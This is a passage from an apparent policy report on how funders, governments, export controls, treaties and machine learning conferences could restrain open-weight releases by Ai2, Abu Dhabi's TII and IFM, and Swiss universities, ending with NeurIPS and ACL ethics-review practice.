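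The project could continue even after a bad result. Ai2 could remove the dangerous material and retrain the model, or publish the paper and most of the data without the weights. It could also keep the weights private and let scientists use the model on Ai2's own machines. NSF's summary of the award already includes a long-term plan to offer the models as a low- or zero-cost service.

### How developers could avoid it

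Ai2 could refuse the condition and give up the rest of the NSF money, which is up to $56.9 million. It might still keep the computers, because under NSF's rules for this programme, the organisation that carries out the project normally owns the infrastructure. A condition is therefore much stronger if NSF imposes it before the chips are bought or installed than if it adds it later.

Changing funders is easiest for small projects. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training of Olmo 3 Think 32B cost less than Google gave Ai2 for climate modelling, and many foundations or companies could pay for another run of that size. At the Olmo 3 base model's chip cost per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million, and one of 2 × 10^26 FLOP about $420 million. Very few donors would give a nonprofit that much. Funding conditions are therefore harder to avoid for larger models, provided the few bodies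 that can pay for such runs adopt similar terms.

Funders' and computing centres' conditions work least well on teams that start from a company's model. A 4-billion-parameter agent such as DR Tulu 2 needs little computing, and a team could rent that from an ordinary cloud service. The NIH approach would help, because it covers all of an institution's work of a given type. If NSF applied its condition to all of Ai2's large or hazardous releases, Ai2 could not avoid it by using Google's money for the risky project. But the condition would not affect EleutherAI or a foreign university with no NSF funding.

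Researchers can also leave, as some did when they moved from Ai2 to Microsoft, a company that NSF does not fund in this way. If the terms of a grant made the funded research unattractive, the funder could lose the team it hoped to influence. A move to Microsoft doesn't necessarily increase the danger, because the company may test its models more thoroughly and keep its weights private.

Donors who value openness may be the hardest obstacle, because they have to agree to the condition. Lambert, for example, sees open models as a protection against a few companies gaining too much power. Such donors could accept a rule that allows publication unless there is evidence of a specific danger, but they would be much less likely to accept one that makes developers prove every release safe.

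The White House AI Action Plan offers some support for such a compromise. It promotes open models, but it also calls for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The American government is evidently willing to attach safety conditions to research money when it considers the danger specific enough. Requiring grant recipients to test whether their open models can help with biological weapons would be a natural extension, but the plan does not propose this.

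### Training without a computing centre

A computing centre can impose conditions because large training runs normally need thousands of chips in one place. The chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights, which requires very fast connections. Nous Research is trying to remove this need with its Psyche network, which spreads training over machines that have different owners and communicate over the internet.

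Each group of machines on Psyche trains on its own share of the text, compresses its proposed changes and sends them to the others. A program on the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger, tracks who is taking part. Without compression, one set of changes for a 40-billion-parameter model would be about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than ten minutes. Nous reported cutting this traffic by a factor of 857 in a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The same reduction for the larger model would cut the sending time to less than a second.

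Nous started training a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience on Psyche in May 2025 and planned to use 20 trillion tokens. The full run would have taken about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the K2 Horizon flagship, but Nous does not appear to have finished it. Nous did use Psyche to post-train the 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3. That model was built on one from the Chinese company ByteDance, so the compute-intensive pretraining had already taken place in an ordinary data centre.

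The largest completed pretraining run over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, which another group trained in early 2026 on a different network. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a fifth of the training compute of the K2 Horizon flagship and less than half the threshold suggested above. Outside estimates put the largest company runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

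The gap may narrow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in late 2025 that the computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against about fivefold for the largest runs overall. At those rates, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. But fast growth is easier from a tiny start, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need far more participants with expensive chips than any project has yet attracted.

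Decentralised training also requires money. The participants in these runs mostly contribute data-centre chips, and they expect payment or digital tokens that may become valuable. Someone still has to choose the data, write the software, start the run and publish the result. On Psyche this has mainly been Nous, which investors fund, and a condition in an NSF or EuroHPC award would not bind it anyway. A public funder could apply its condition to every large model that Ai2 or the Swiss universities release, wherever they train it, so that decentralised training would not let them avoid the condition.

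## Can agreements between governments bind state-funded developers?

Governments have more direct control over the developers they own than grant agencies or industry associations do. An NSF grant condition can't bind an institute funded by Abu Dhabi, and an industry association can't discipline a developer that never joined it. But if Abu Dhabi's rulers agreed with other states that nobody should publish a model above a certain level of danger, they could order TII and IFM to comply, whether or not either institute had signed a pledge. A treaty might therefore bind a state institute faster than a company, since a government usually has to pass a law to bind companies.

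Abu Dhabi can clearly give such an order to TII and almost certainly to IFM, while the Swiss government would probably need a new law. But no published agreement is known to require either government to give one, not even those under which the UAE buys American AI chips.

### Who could give the order

A 2020 Abu Dhabi law created ATRC, TII's parent. According to ASPIRE, another ATRC organisation, the law attached ATRC to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, whose chairman appoints ATRC's board. ATRC sets research priorities in line with the government's "directives and aspirations". It also drafts the standards for approving and funding research contracts, and submits them to the cabinet for approval.

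According to ATRC, Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs both the Executive Council and ATRC's own board. An instruction to test models before release would therefore only have to pass from him to ATRC's secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, and then to TII. ATRC could also make such tests a condition of funding.

Abu Dhabi has had a separate council for AI policy since January 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024). Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and G42, and the crown prince is his deputy on the council. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists Al Bannai and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, among the members. A release rule from this council would have the backing of the people who run TII's parent and the emirate's main AI company, but they would also be judging their own projects.

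How the government could bind IFM is less well documented. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, is also president of its parent university, MBZUAI, so an instruction to the university would go straight to him. ATRC's responsibilities include noncommercial academic research and grants to academic institutions, which may give it some authority over the university too. It is unclear whether MBZUAI's charter protects its academic decisions. The university does work closely with the state. It is training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, according to WAM.

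The UAE's federal government makes treaties, while TII and MBZUAI belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. This division matters little because Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed is both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, though it would be a serious obstacle in many other federations.

The ruler's direct control has a drawback for safety because he could also order TII to publish a model that its own testers wanted to hold back, and nobody in the chain of command is independent of him.

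In Switzerland, by contrast, the constitution guarantees freedom of research, and federal law makes ETH Zurich and EPFL autonomous. The government appoints their presidents and sets the institutions' goals every four years, but it has no general power to veto a publication. Any restriction on research must have a legal basis, serve a public interest and be no stricter than necessary. Switzerland's existing restrictions on human embryo research meet these conditions. A ban on publishing the weights of models found in testing to help with biological weapons might meet them too, but a ban on all large open models probably would not.

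A treaty that required important new legislation would have to go through the Swiss parliament, and opponents could force a referendum on it. Switzerland would therefore be much slower than Abu Dhabi to bind its developers. But once it had, a court could enforce the rule, and a later government could not quietly drop it.

### What governments have agreed so far

In May 2024, the day after TII and the companies announced their commitments in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement. The UAE and Switzerland signed it, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They promised to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the next summit.

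Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would work out where risks become severe. Abu Dhabi's government helps set the thresholds and also owns a developer that has to respect them. The ministers did not discuss this overlap in the published summary, and they made no promise about their own institutes' releases.

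| Instrument | Legally binding | UAE | Switzerland | Effect on a public body's model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Signed | Signed | General call for developers to test frontier models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | Signed | Signed | Promise to propose shared risk thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Signed | Signed | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | No | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Unclear |
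| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Not known to have signed | Signed in 2025 | Risk assessment once a system is available for use |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | No | Not a founding member | Not a founding member | None; members test models together |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2025 | No | Can take part | Can take part | None; a forum for talks |
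| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Party | Party | Forbids helping anyone make chemical weapons |

The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, did not include the shared thresholds. Wider access to AI was a main theme of the New Delhi summit a year later, so there is little reason to expect its declaration to limit open releases.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding instrument in the table that was written for AI. It requires member states to apply its rules to public authorities, a term that its explanatory report extends to public-law bodies in general. ETH Zurich is such a body. The convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would cover Apertus during training but not after the Swiss team published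 it.

Even then, the convention would require little. States have to make sure that someone assesses and reduces the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that helped terrorists make a weapon would threaten the right to life, so Switzerland could use the convention as a basis for requiring tests. But it has to ratify the convention and adapt its own law first. The convention also sets no threshold and does not forbid publishing a model that fails.

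The Chemical Weapons Convention, an older treaty, may be more useful. It forbids a state to help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits, including making chemical weapons. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, and these could include a government research institute. Publishing an ordinary language model would not break the ban on assistance, because assistance normally implies some knowledge of its effect. A government would have a much weaker defence if it published a model after its own tests had shown that the model could guide someone through making a nerve agent. The Seoul ministers mentioned this convention and its biological counterpart when they described severe risks.

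Negotiators could therefore start modestly, without a new AI treaty. The UAE and Switzerland could declare that they consider such a release a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and tell their institutes to test for it. The rule would cover only chemical weapons, though, and no state is known to have interpreted the convention this way.

The network of AI safety institutes and the UN dialogue could help with testing and talks, but neither can bind a developer. The network's ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, compare methods and run joint tests. The UN dialogue includes nearly every country, and its wider aims favour openness. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members counted open AI models among the digital public goods they wanted to develop, so a proposal to restrict such models would have to overcome that commitment.

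### American chips in Abu Dhabi

The United States has more influence over Abu Dhabi's AI developers than any of these bodies, because it controls exports of the best chips. On 15 May 2025 the two countries agreed to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick signed for the United States and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council, for the Emirati side, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. G42 is leading construction, which starts with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The first 250 megawatts were expected in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

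In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but the first batch did not arrive until May 2026. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, a fiftieth of the planned campus's capacity.

That is still a lot of computing for a noncommercial developer. If each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the whole allotment does about 3.5 × 10^19 a second. A run the size of the K2 Horizon flagship's, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about 19 hours, and one of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about 33 days. IFM is not known to have such access to G42's chips, but the emirate could grant it.

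The published conditions on these exports concern the security of the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) adds that the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would monitor compliance. Microsoft described the terms of its own UAE approvals as "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

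G42 built a compliance system for its American chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, and got it approved under BIS guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says such systems in the UAE are meant to provide physical security and cybersecurity and to keep chips from being diverted to forbidden users. These descriptions don't mention what customers may train on the chips or whether they may publish the result.

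In July 2026 the United States replaced case-by-case licences for advanced AI chips in the UAE with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive the chips there without a licence. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.

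The rule does not name TII or MBZUAI. TII can import chips freely if BIS regards it as part of a government agency, but it needs a licence or its own place on the list if BIS regards it as a separate state company or a grantee. The same uncertainty applies to MBZUAI. Either institute could probably avoid the problem by renting computing power from Core42, since export licences mainly control who receives the chips.

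A good time to set a condition on releasing models would be when a developer applies to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security assistant. They consider American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. They could approve TII on condition that it tests whether its largest models can help with biological weapons before it publishes them. But nothing in the rule suggests that they plan to do this.

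The rule may have loosened control over G42. A Just Security article argues that the earlier security conditions no longer apply because the government had imposed them through individual licences. The article found no new security commitments from the UAE in return. Under the Federal Register text, general bans on dangerous end uses remain in force, but they do not require testing of open models.

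### Two American rules that came close

An earlier American rule did try to control model weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, treated certain weights as an export in their own right. It covered such weights even if a foreign developer produced them abroad, provided the data centre used advanced American chips. It also covered fine-tuned versions. A large model trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips could therefore have fallen under American export law.

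But the controls applied only to closed weights, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). They also covered only models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, far more than any known Emirati model has used. IFM could have trained a model above that threshold and avoided the controls by publishing its weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

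The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power they cannot import. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to or for companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

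Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes an explanation of the rule saying that a data centre may count as serving a Chinese company if it rents to a non-Chinese customer that is "providing SI models" to a Chinese company. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. This could matter to open developers. If IFM trains a model in a UAE data centre and publishes the weights, and Alibaba downloads them, IFM has arguably provided a model to a Chinese company.

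Holland & Knight do not discuss free downloads, and BIS probably did not mean to include them. American export law generally does not restrict published information, and the rule's stated purpose is to control remote access to chips. If BIS adopted the broad reading, suppliers would have to ask whether a data centre's customers publish their weights. That could discourage open releases from the UAE, regardless of the models' capabilities, while Ai2 could continue as before because its cluster is in Texas.

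None of the published American terms clearly restricts the open release of a model that TII or IFM trains on American chips. Unpublished licences or side agreements might, but no official has mentioned such a clause. A future agreement could add one. G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews the approvals, and the United States could ask for a release-testing rule during talks over renewal.

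The demand that G42 become an American company may complicate matters. Export-control experts consulted for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) did not know whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority of its shares. Either change would give American officials more authority over G42's chips, but not over TII or MBZUAI unless one of them depended on those chips.

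### Why a government might refuse

Open models bring their sponsors prestige. ATRC puts Falcon first on its list of achievements and says the models "outperform tech giants". When Xing launched K2 Horizon, he told WAM that the most important technology of the age "should be built with the world, not kept from it". A government that has publicized sharing its models would find it awkward to announce that the next one is too dangerous to release.

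Another motive is to depend less on foreign suppliers. Computer Weekly presents the Falcon Foundation as a way to do this and to keep organisations running if a supplier cuts them off. Al Bannai said such initiatives were steering AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility". The Swiss team gave much the same reason for building Apertus.

Emirati officials might also object to giving foreigners a say over a national project. G42 already faces this problem in selling "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computers while keeping legal and political control of their work. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer, because customers want a service outside the reach of American law. Requiring American testers to approve each Falcon or K2 model would raise a similar objection, even if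 the tests covered only weapons.

Supporting particular languages is a much weaker reason to refuse an agreement. TII wants models that understand Emirati Arabic, and the Swiss team wants good coverage of languages that companies neglect. Neither aim requires publishing a model that can help make a biological weapon. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would not affect most language models, but a limit on computing power might restrict a large multilingual model even if it had no dangerous capabilities.

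The UAE wants independence, but its AI programme runs largely on American chips. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025) describes the November chip approval as another milestone in a trusted partnership between the two countries. A government that values this partnership might accept a narrow release rule, especially if it applied to both sides. It would be harder to persuade if the United States asked TII to hold back models while Nvidia and Meta remained free to publish theirs. American officials can't simply order those companies to stop, so the UAE could carry out a shared rule more easily than the United States could.

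Abu Dhabi could also reasonably ask what its own restraint would achieve while Chinese companies keep publishing stronger open models. China sent representatives to the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministerial statement.

### Checking and enforcing a promise

An open release is easy to detect, because the developer announces it and anyone can download the files. Another government could test K2 Horizon without asking Abu Dhabi's permission. But nobody can recall published weights, so a useful agreement would also need a check before release.

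A 30-day outside review before publication, like the one suggested for funders, would also work here. The testers would record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. After the release, anyone could compute the hash of the public files to check whether they matched the tested ones. Each checkpoint under review would need its own hash.

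State institutes may be more willing than companies to let a foreign laboratory test their models before release. Anthropic or OpenAI would risk its main commercial secret by handing over its weights, while IFM would be sharing weights it plans to publish a month later. If Abu Dhabi still objected, the testers could work there on computers without an internet connection. The governments would have to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how the model helps with a weapon would be useful to attackers.

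This check would work only for models the institute declared. A researcher could leak an untested checkpoint, or the state could publish a model through a friendly company and deny responsibility. Inspectors could look for large undeclared runs in the data centres' records, but G42's authorised chips could finish a run the size of K2 Horizon's in less than a day. Improving a company's open model would take even less time. An agreement would therefore have to cover any body the state owns, controls or pays to train a model, not just named institutes.

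Enforcement is harder than detection. The United States could let G42's chip approvals lapse in April 2027, but it could not easily take back chips already in Abu Dhabi. It also has reasons to avoid a dispute. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and cooperates with the American military in the war against Iran. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake, which own shares in G42, would lobby against a cut-off, as EnterpriseAM points out. Washington is unlikely to put these interests at risk over a test that TII skipped.

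A smaller penalty would be more credible. The United States and the UAE could agree in advance that a missed test delays the next chip shipment until the results arrive. The United States would then not have to decide during a dispute whether the offence was serious enough to punish, and the UAE would know what the penalty was. This would work only while the UAE still wanted more American chips. Switzerland has no comparable published arrangement with the United States, so its own courts and parliament would have to enforce the rule there.

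### Laboratories in other countries

IFM has sites in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley laboratory, joined Xing in speaking publicly for the K2 Horizon release, so the laboratory's staff evidently contribute substantially to the work. Under a treaty that covered only activities on Emirati soil, IFM could train a model in Abu Dhabi and publish it from California.

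The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for closing this gap. It requires each member state to extend its criminal ban to its citizens wherever they are. An AI agreement could similarly make the UAE responsible for every model that an institute under its control trains or publishes, at home or abroad. Abu Dhabi could carry this out without powers in California, by instructing the university and no longer paying for the project.

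The host country would have to help with inspections, since Emirati officials can't demand records from a data centre in France or California. The host country's AI laws would also still apply to any model they cover. But an agreement should name one government as responsible for the test, or France, the United States and the UAE might each assume that another had done it.

Abu Dhabi would find it harder to control staff abroad than the institute itself. A researcher in California can resign, join another laboratory and use what she has learned, and much of IFM's method is already public. Abu Dhabi could stop paying her and could sue if she took unpublished weights, but it could not prevent her from training a similar model for an employer outside the agreement.

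## Do machine learning conferences restrain academic releases?

Universities and laboratories judge machine learning researchers largely by their papers at a few conferences, mainly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and, for language research, the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Researchers still need to publish when they move to another country. If these conferences accepted papers on new models only from teams that had released those models responsibly, they could influence researchers in Seattle, Zurich and Abu Dhabi without a law or a treaty.

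NeurIPS already has a rule on responsible release. It probably does little to restrain open models, because the organisers rarely reject papers on ethical grounds and developers usually publish the weights before anyone reviews the paper.

The conferences do reach academic researchers. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, counted 51 papers with authors from ETH Zurich and 30 with authors from EPFL among the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020. About 39% of the papers had at least one author from a company, so a strict rule would affect companies such as Google (240 papers) as well as universities.

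### The rules at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement describing the good and bad effects the work might have on society. It also began sending some papers to ethics reviewers. Authors could easily have misunderstood what could get a paper rejected. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's FAQ page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The organisers may have meant that they could reject a paper for harmful research but not for a poor statement.

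A year later NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact. It published a draft code of ethics in 2022 and the full code in 2023. The code contains few bans, though NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) states that models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", such as making users accept a code of conduct before they get access. The matching checklist question asks authors whether they have such safeguards and gives pretrained language models as an example of a risky release. Authors who publish data scraped from the internet should also explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images.

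Anyone can download Olmo 3 or K2 Horizon without agreeing to usage rules, so neither matches the example in the code. Ai2 and IFM could argue that refusal training is also a safeguard, and a longer version of the guidance, which *ReviewGuard* (2026) reproduces, does mention safety filters. But NeurIPS doesn't ask whether a safeguard would still work after retraining, which matters most for an open model.

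Authors also decide for themselves whether their model is risky. *ReviewGuard* describes models that assist with peer review and answers "N/A", citing no serious potential for misuse. That is reasonable for a reviewing assistant, but the developer of a general model could give the same answer without testing the model. NeurIPS tells authors in its checklist guidelines that answering "no" or "n/a" is generally not grounds for rejection.

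The same rules also encourage openness. The code urges authors to make weights and source code accessible so that outsiders can examine them, and the checklist asks for some way to reproduce the results. But NeurIPS accepts limited access, for example for registered users, so a team could keep a dangerous model's weights private and still publish a paper about it.

### ICML, ICLR and the ACL

ICML has required impact statements since 2024, but authors who see nothing special to discuss can use a standard sentence. ICLR has a code of ethics and lets authors add an ethics statement. Neither approach puts much pressure on a team that has already decided to publish its weights.

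The ACL's conferences use a responsible research checklist that their shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors must complete it and discuss the limitations and possible social effects of their work in the paper. The checklist has questions about risks and about the intended use of anything authors create, but none closely equivalent to the NeurIPS question about safeguards.

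EMNLP, one of the ACL's conferences, published the completed checklists for all papers it accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) gathers 3,214 of these papers and their checklist answers. The published answers at least let outsiders compare what a team claimed about its model with what it released.

Computer security conferences are stricter than machine learning conferences. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences, all of which can reject a paper that breaks their ethics requirements. USENIX also requires authors to analyse who might be affected, weigh benefits against harms and describe what they did to reduce the harms. None of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse, but USENIX and one other conference ask for this in some cases or encourage it.

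### A paper's path through ethics review

Suppose a Swiss team had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2026 about a model unusually good at biology, and planned to publish the weights. A technical reviewer or the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, could have flagged the paper as a possible breach of the code. NeurIPS would then have sent it to ethics reviewers, whose main review period ran from 6 to 20 July, according to the call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). Each took up to five papers.

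The ethics reviewers first decide whether the concern is valid. NeurIPS also asks them to look for problems that nobody flagged, judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks, and suggest further measures. The Swiss team could have read and replied to their comments. The technical reviewers and the area chair would then have considered the comments along with the paper's scientific merit.

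Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. In past years the chairs have also accepted papers on condition that the authors made certain changes. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethics reviewers that year recommended changes ranging from a fuller discussion of harms to a different dataset or limits on the distribution of code and data.

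The chairs could therefore have told the Swiss team to require people to apply for access to its weights. But the organisers' accounts of the 2020 to 2023 reviews don't mention any team that had to restrict a language model. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that nobody checks whether authors have followed the ethics reviewers' advice unless the chairs make acceptance conditional.

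### What authors wrote about harm

Ashurst and colleagues analysed the impact statements in all 1,898 papers from NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so this statement did not come from an academic team considering an open release.

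Ashurst and colleagues estimated how many authors named harms by searching the statements for synonyms of "negative". They found at least one in 80% of the statements, and at least one synonym of "positive" in 90%. They call this a crude measure. An author can describe a harm such as surveillance without using any of these words, or can write that the work has no negative effects.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements instead. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of them, privacy in 19% and effects on the media, such as fake news, in 6%. Efficiency, usually a technical benefit, came up in 30%. Some authors denied that their work could do any harm. Others argued that their work was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved an existing capability. This is the marginal-risk argument, and they could make it without comparing their work with existing tools.

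Both studies cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom spent less than two hours on their statement. NeurIPS had given them little guidance and no standard of quality, so a short statement was a sensible response to the rule.

When the statement became optional in 2021, most authors left it out. Liu and colleagues searched the papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (32.9%). They then read 231 of these discussions closely. In 14%, the authors wrote that malicious people might use their work. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% (five papers) had put one into practice. The last figure matters most for model releases, because a developer has to apply safeguards before publication.

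### How often the chairs reject a paper

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Papers flagged or reviewed for ethics | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,000 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 flagged | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | Not reported | Not reported |

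The 2020 figures come from the program chairs, as quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, but VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four rejections. Ethics reviews rose so sharply in 2021 partly because NeurIPS began reviewing every flagged paper, including those it was likely to reject anyway.

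In 2022 the NeurIPS ethics chairs found problems severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers in the datasets and benchmarks track. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) does not report what the track's chairs decided. It counts 500 flagged papers that year, while NeurIPS (2023) gives 474 without explaining the difference. It is unclear how many papers the conference has rejected on ethical grounds since then.

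In the NeurIPS main track in 2021, the chairs rejected or set conditions for nine of 9,122 papers, about one in a thousand. Much of the research is surely harmless, but the rate could also be low because the chairs can act only on papers that someone flags, and reviewers often disagree about which ones to flag. As an experiment that year, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

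Reviewers may flag more papers for ethical concerns if organisers ask them about ethics directly. In 2021, NAACL, one of the ACL's conferences, asked reviewers to consider a list of ethics questions for each paper. They flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%, according to NAACL (2021). The rate at NeurIPS was 2.9%, but part of the difference may be because language research raises more of these concerns than the theoretical work at NeurIPS.

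The ethics reviewers also have limited expertise. Of the 105 reviewers NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, and 34 in privacy and security. None of the seven categories of expertise was specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. Even a specialist could not establish in a two-week review whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. The reviewer would have to rely on the developer's own tests, which the checklist doesn't require.

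### Whether the rules changed behaviour

The best evidence that the rules work concerns a much simpler issue, how researchers treat people paid to label data or take part in experiments. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) compares papers that used such workers between 2018 and 2021. Few of these papers at NeurIPS mentioned research ethics in 2018 and 2019. In 2020, when NeurIPS required impact statements, 18% discussed review by an ethics board and 12% disclosed what they paid.

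The 2021 checklist explicitly asked about both. Disclosure of pay rose sharply, but other disclosures did not increase significantly. At ICLR, none of the 41 relevant papers from 2018 and 2019 disclosed any of the details the researchers looked for. Disclosures remained very rare after ICLR introduced its code of ethics, which asks for fewer of those details.

A specific question can therefore change what authors report, though it doesn't always do so. NeurIPS could ask authors who submit papers on large models whether anyone tested, before release, if the model could help someone make biological weapons, and what the tests found. This would be harder to answer than a question about wages, which takes a single number, because a useful answer requires an expensive test. Many authors might answer "no", which the current rules allow.

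The 2023 ethics chairs concluded that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, because reviewers had flagged 11% of the papers in the datasets and benchmarks track, down from 25% in 2022. The chairs may be right, but submissions had also more than doubled, so the mix of papers may have changed, or reviewers may have looked less closely.

### The weights come first

NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint before or during review, and most developers of open models publish the weights at about the same time. Ai2 posted its paper on Olmo Hybrid, an experimental model design, in April 2026 and presented it at COLM, a conference on language modelling, in October. The same week, *Nature* published Ai2's paper on Bolmo, a method for making language models work with bytes instead of word fragments. Ai2 (2026) says it released "additional checkpoints" alongside the article, so others were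 already public.

Earlier releases followed the same order. Ai2 published the weights of its first OLMo model in February 2024, six months before presenting the paper at the ACL's annual meeting. TII released Falcon-40B in May 2023, and its paper on the model's training data appeared at NeurIPS that December. If the reviewers had found a serious danger in either model, thousands of people would already have had copies.

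Many major technical reports never go through peer review. Those on Olmo 3, K2 Horizon and Falcon-H1R appeared without it, and no peer-reviewed versions are known. IFM published the K2 Horizon report two months after the model's weights. If a conference rejected the report in 2027, its authors would miss out on some credit, but the model would remain available.

A late penalty can still deter people who expect it. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate a paper after publication, revoke its published status and inform the authors' institutions. For a doctoral student, that could be worse than a fine. But the chairs use this penalty so rarely that it is unlikely to influence a team's plans. The team can also submit the paper elsewhere, leave it as a preprint or publish it on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

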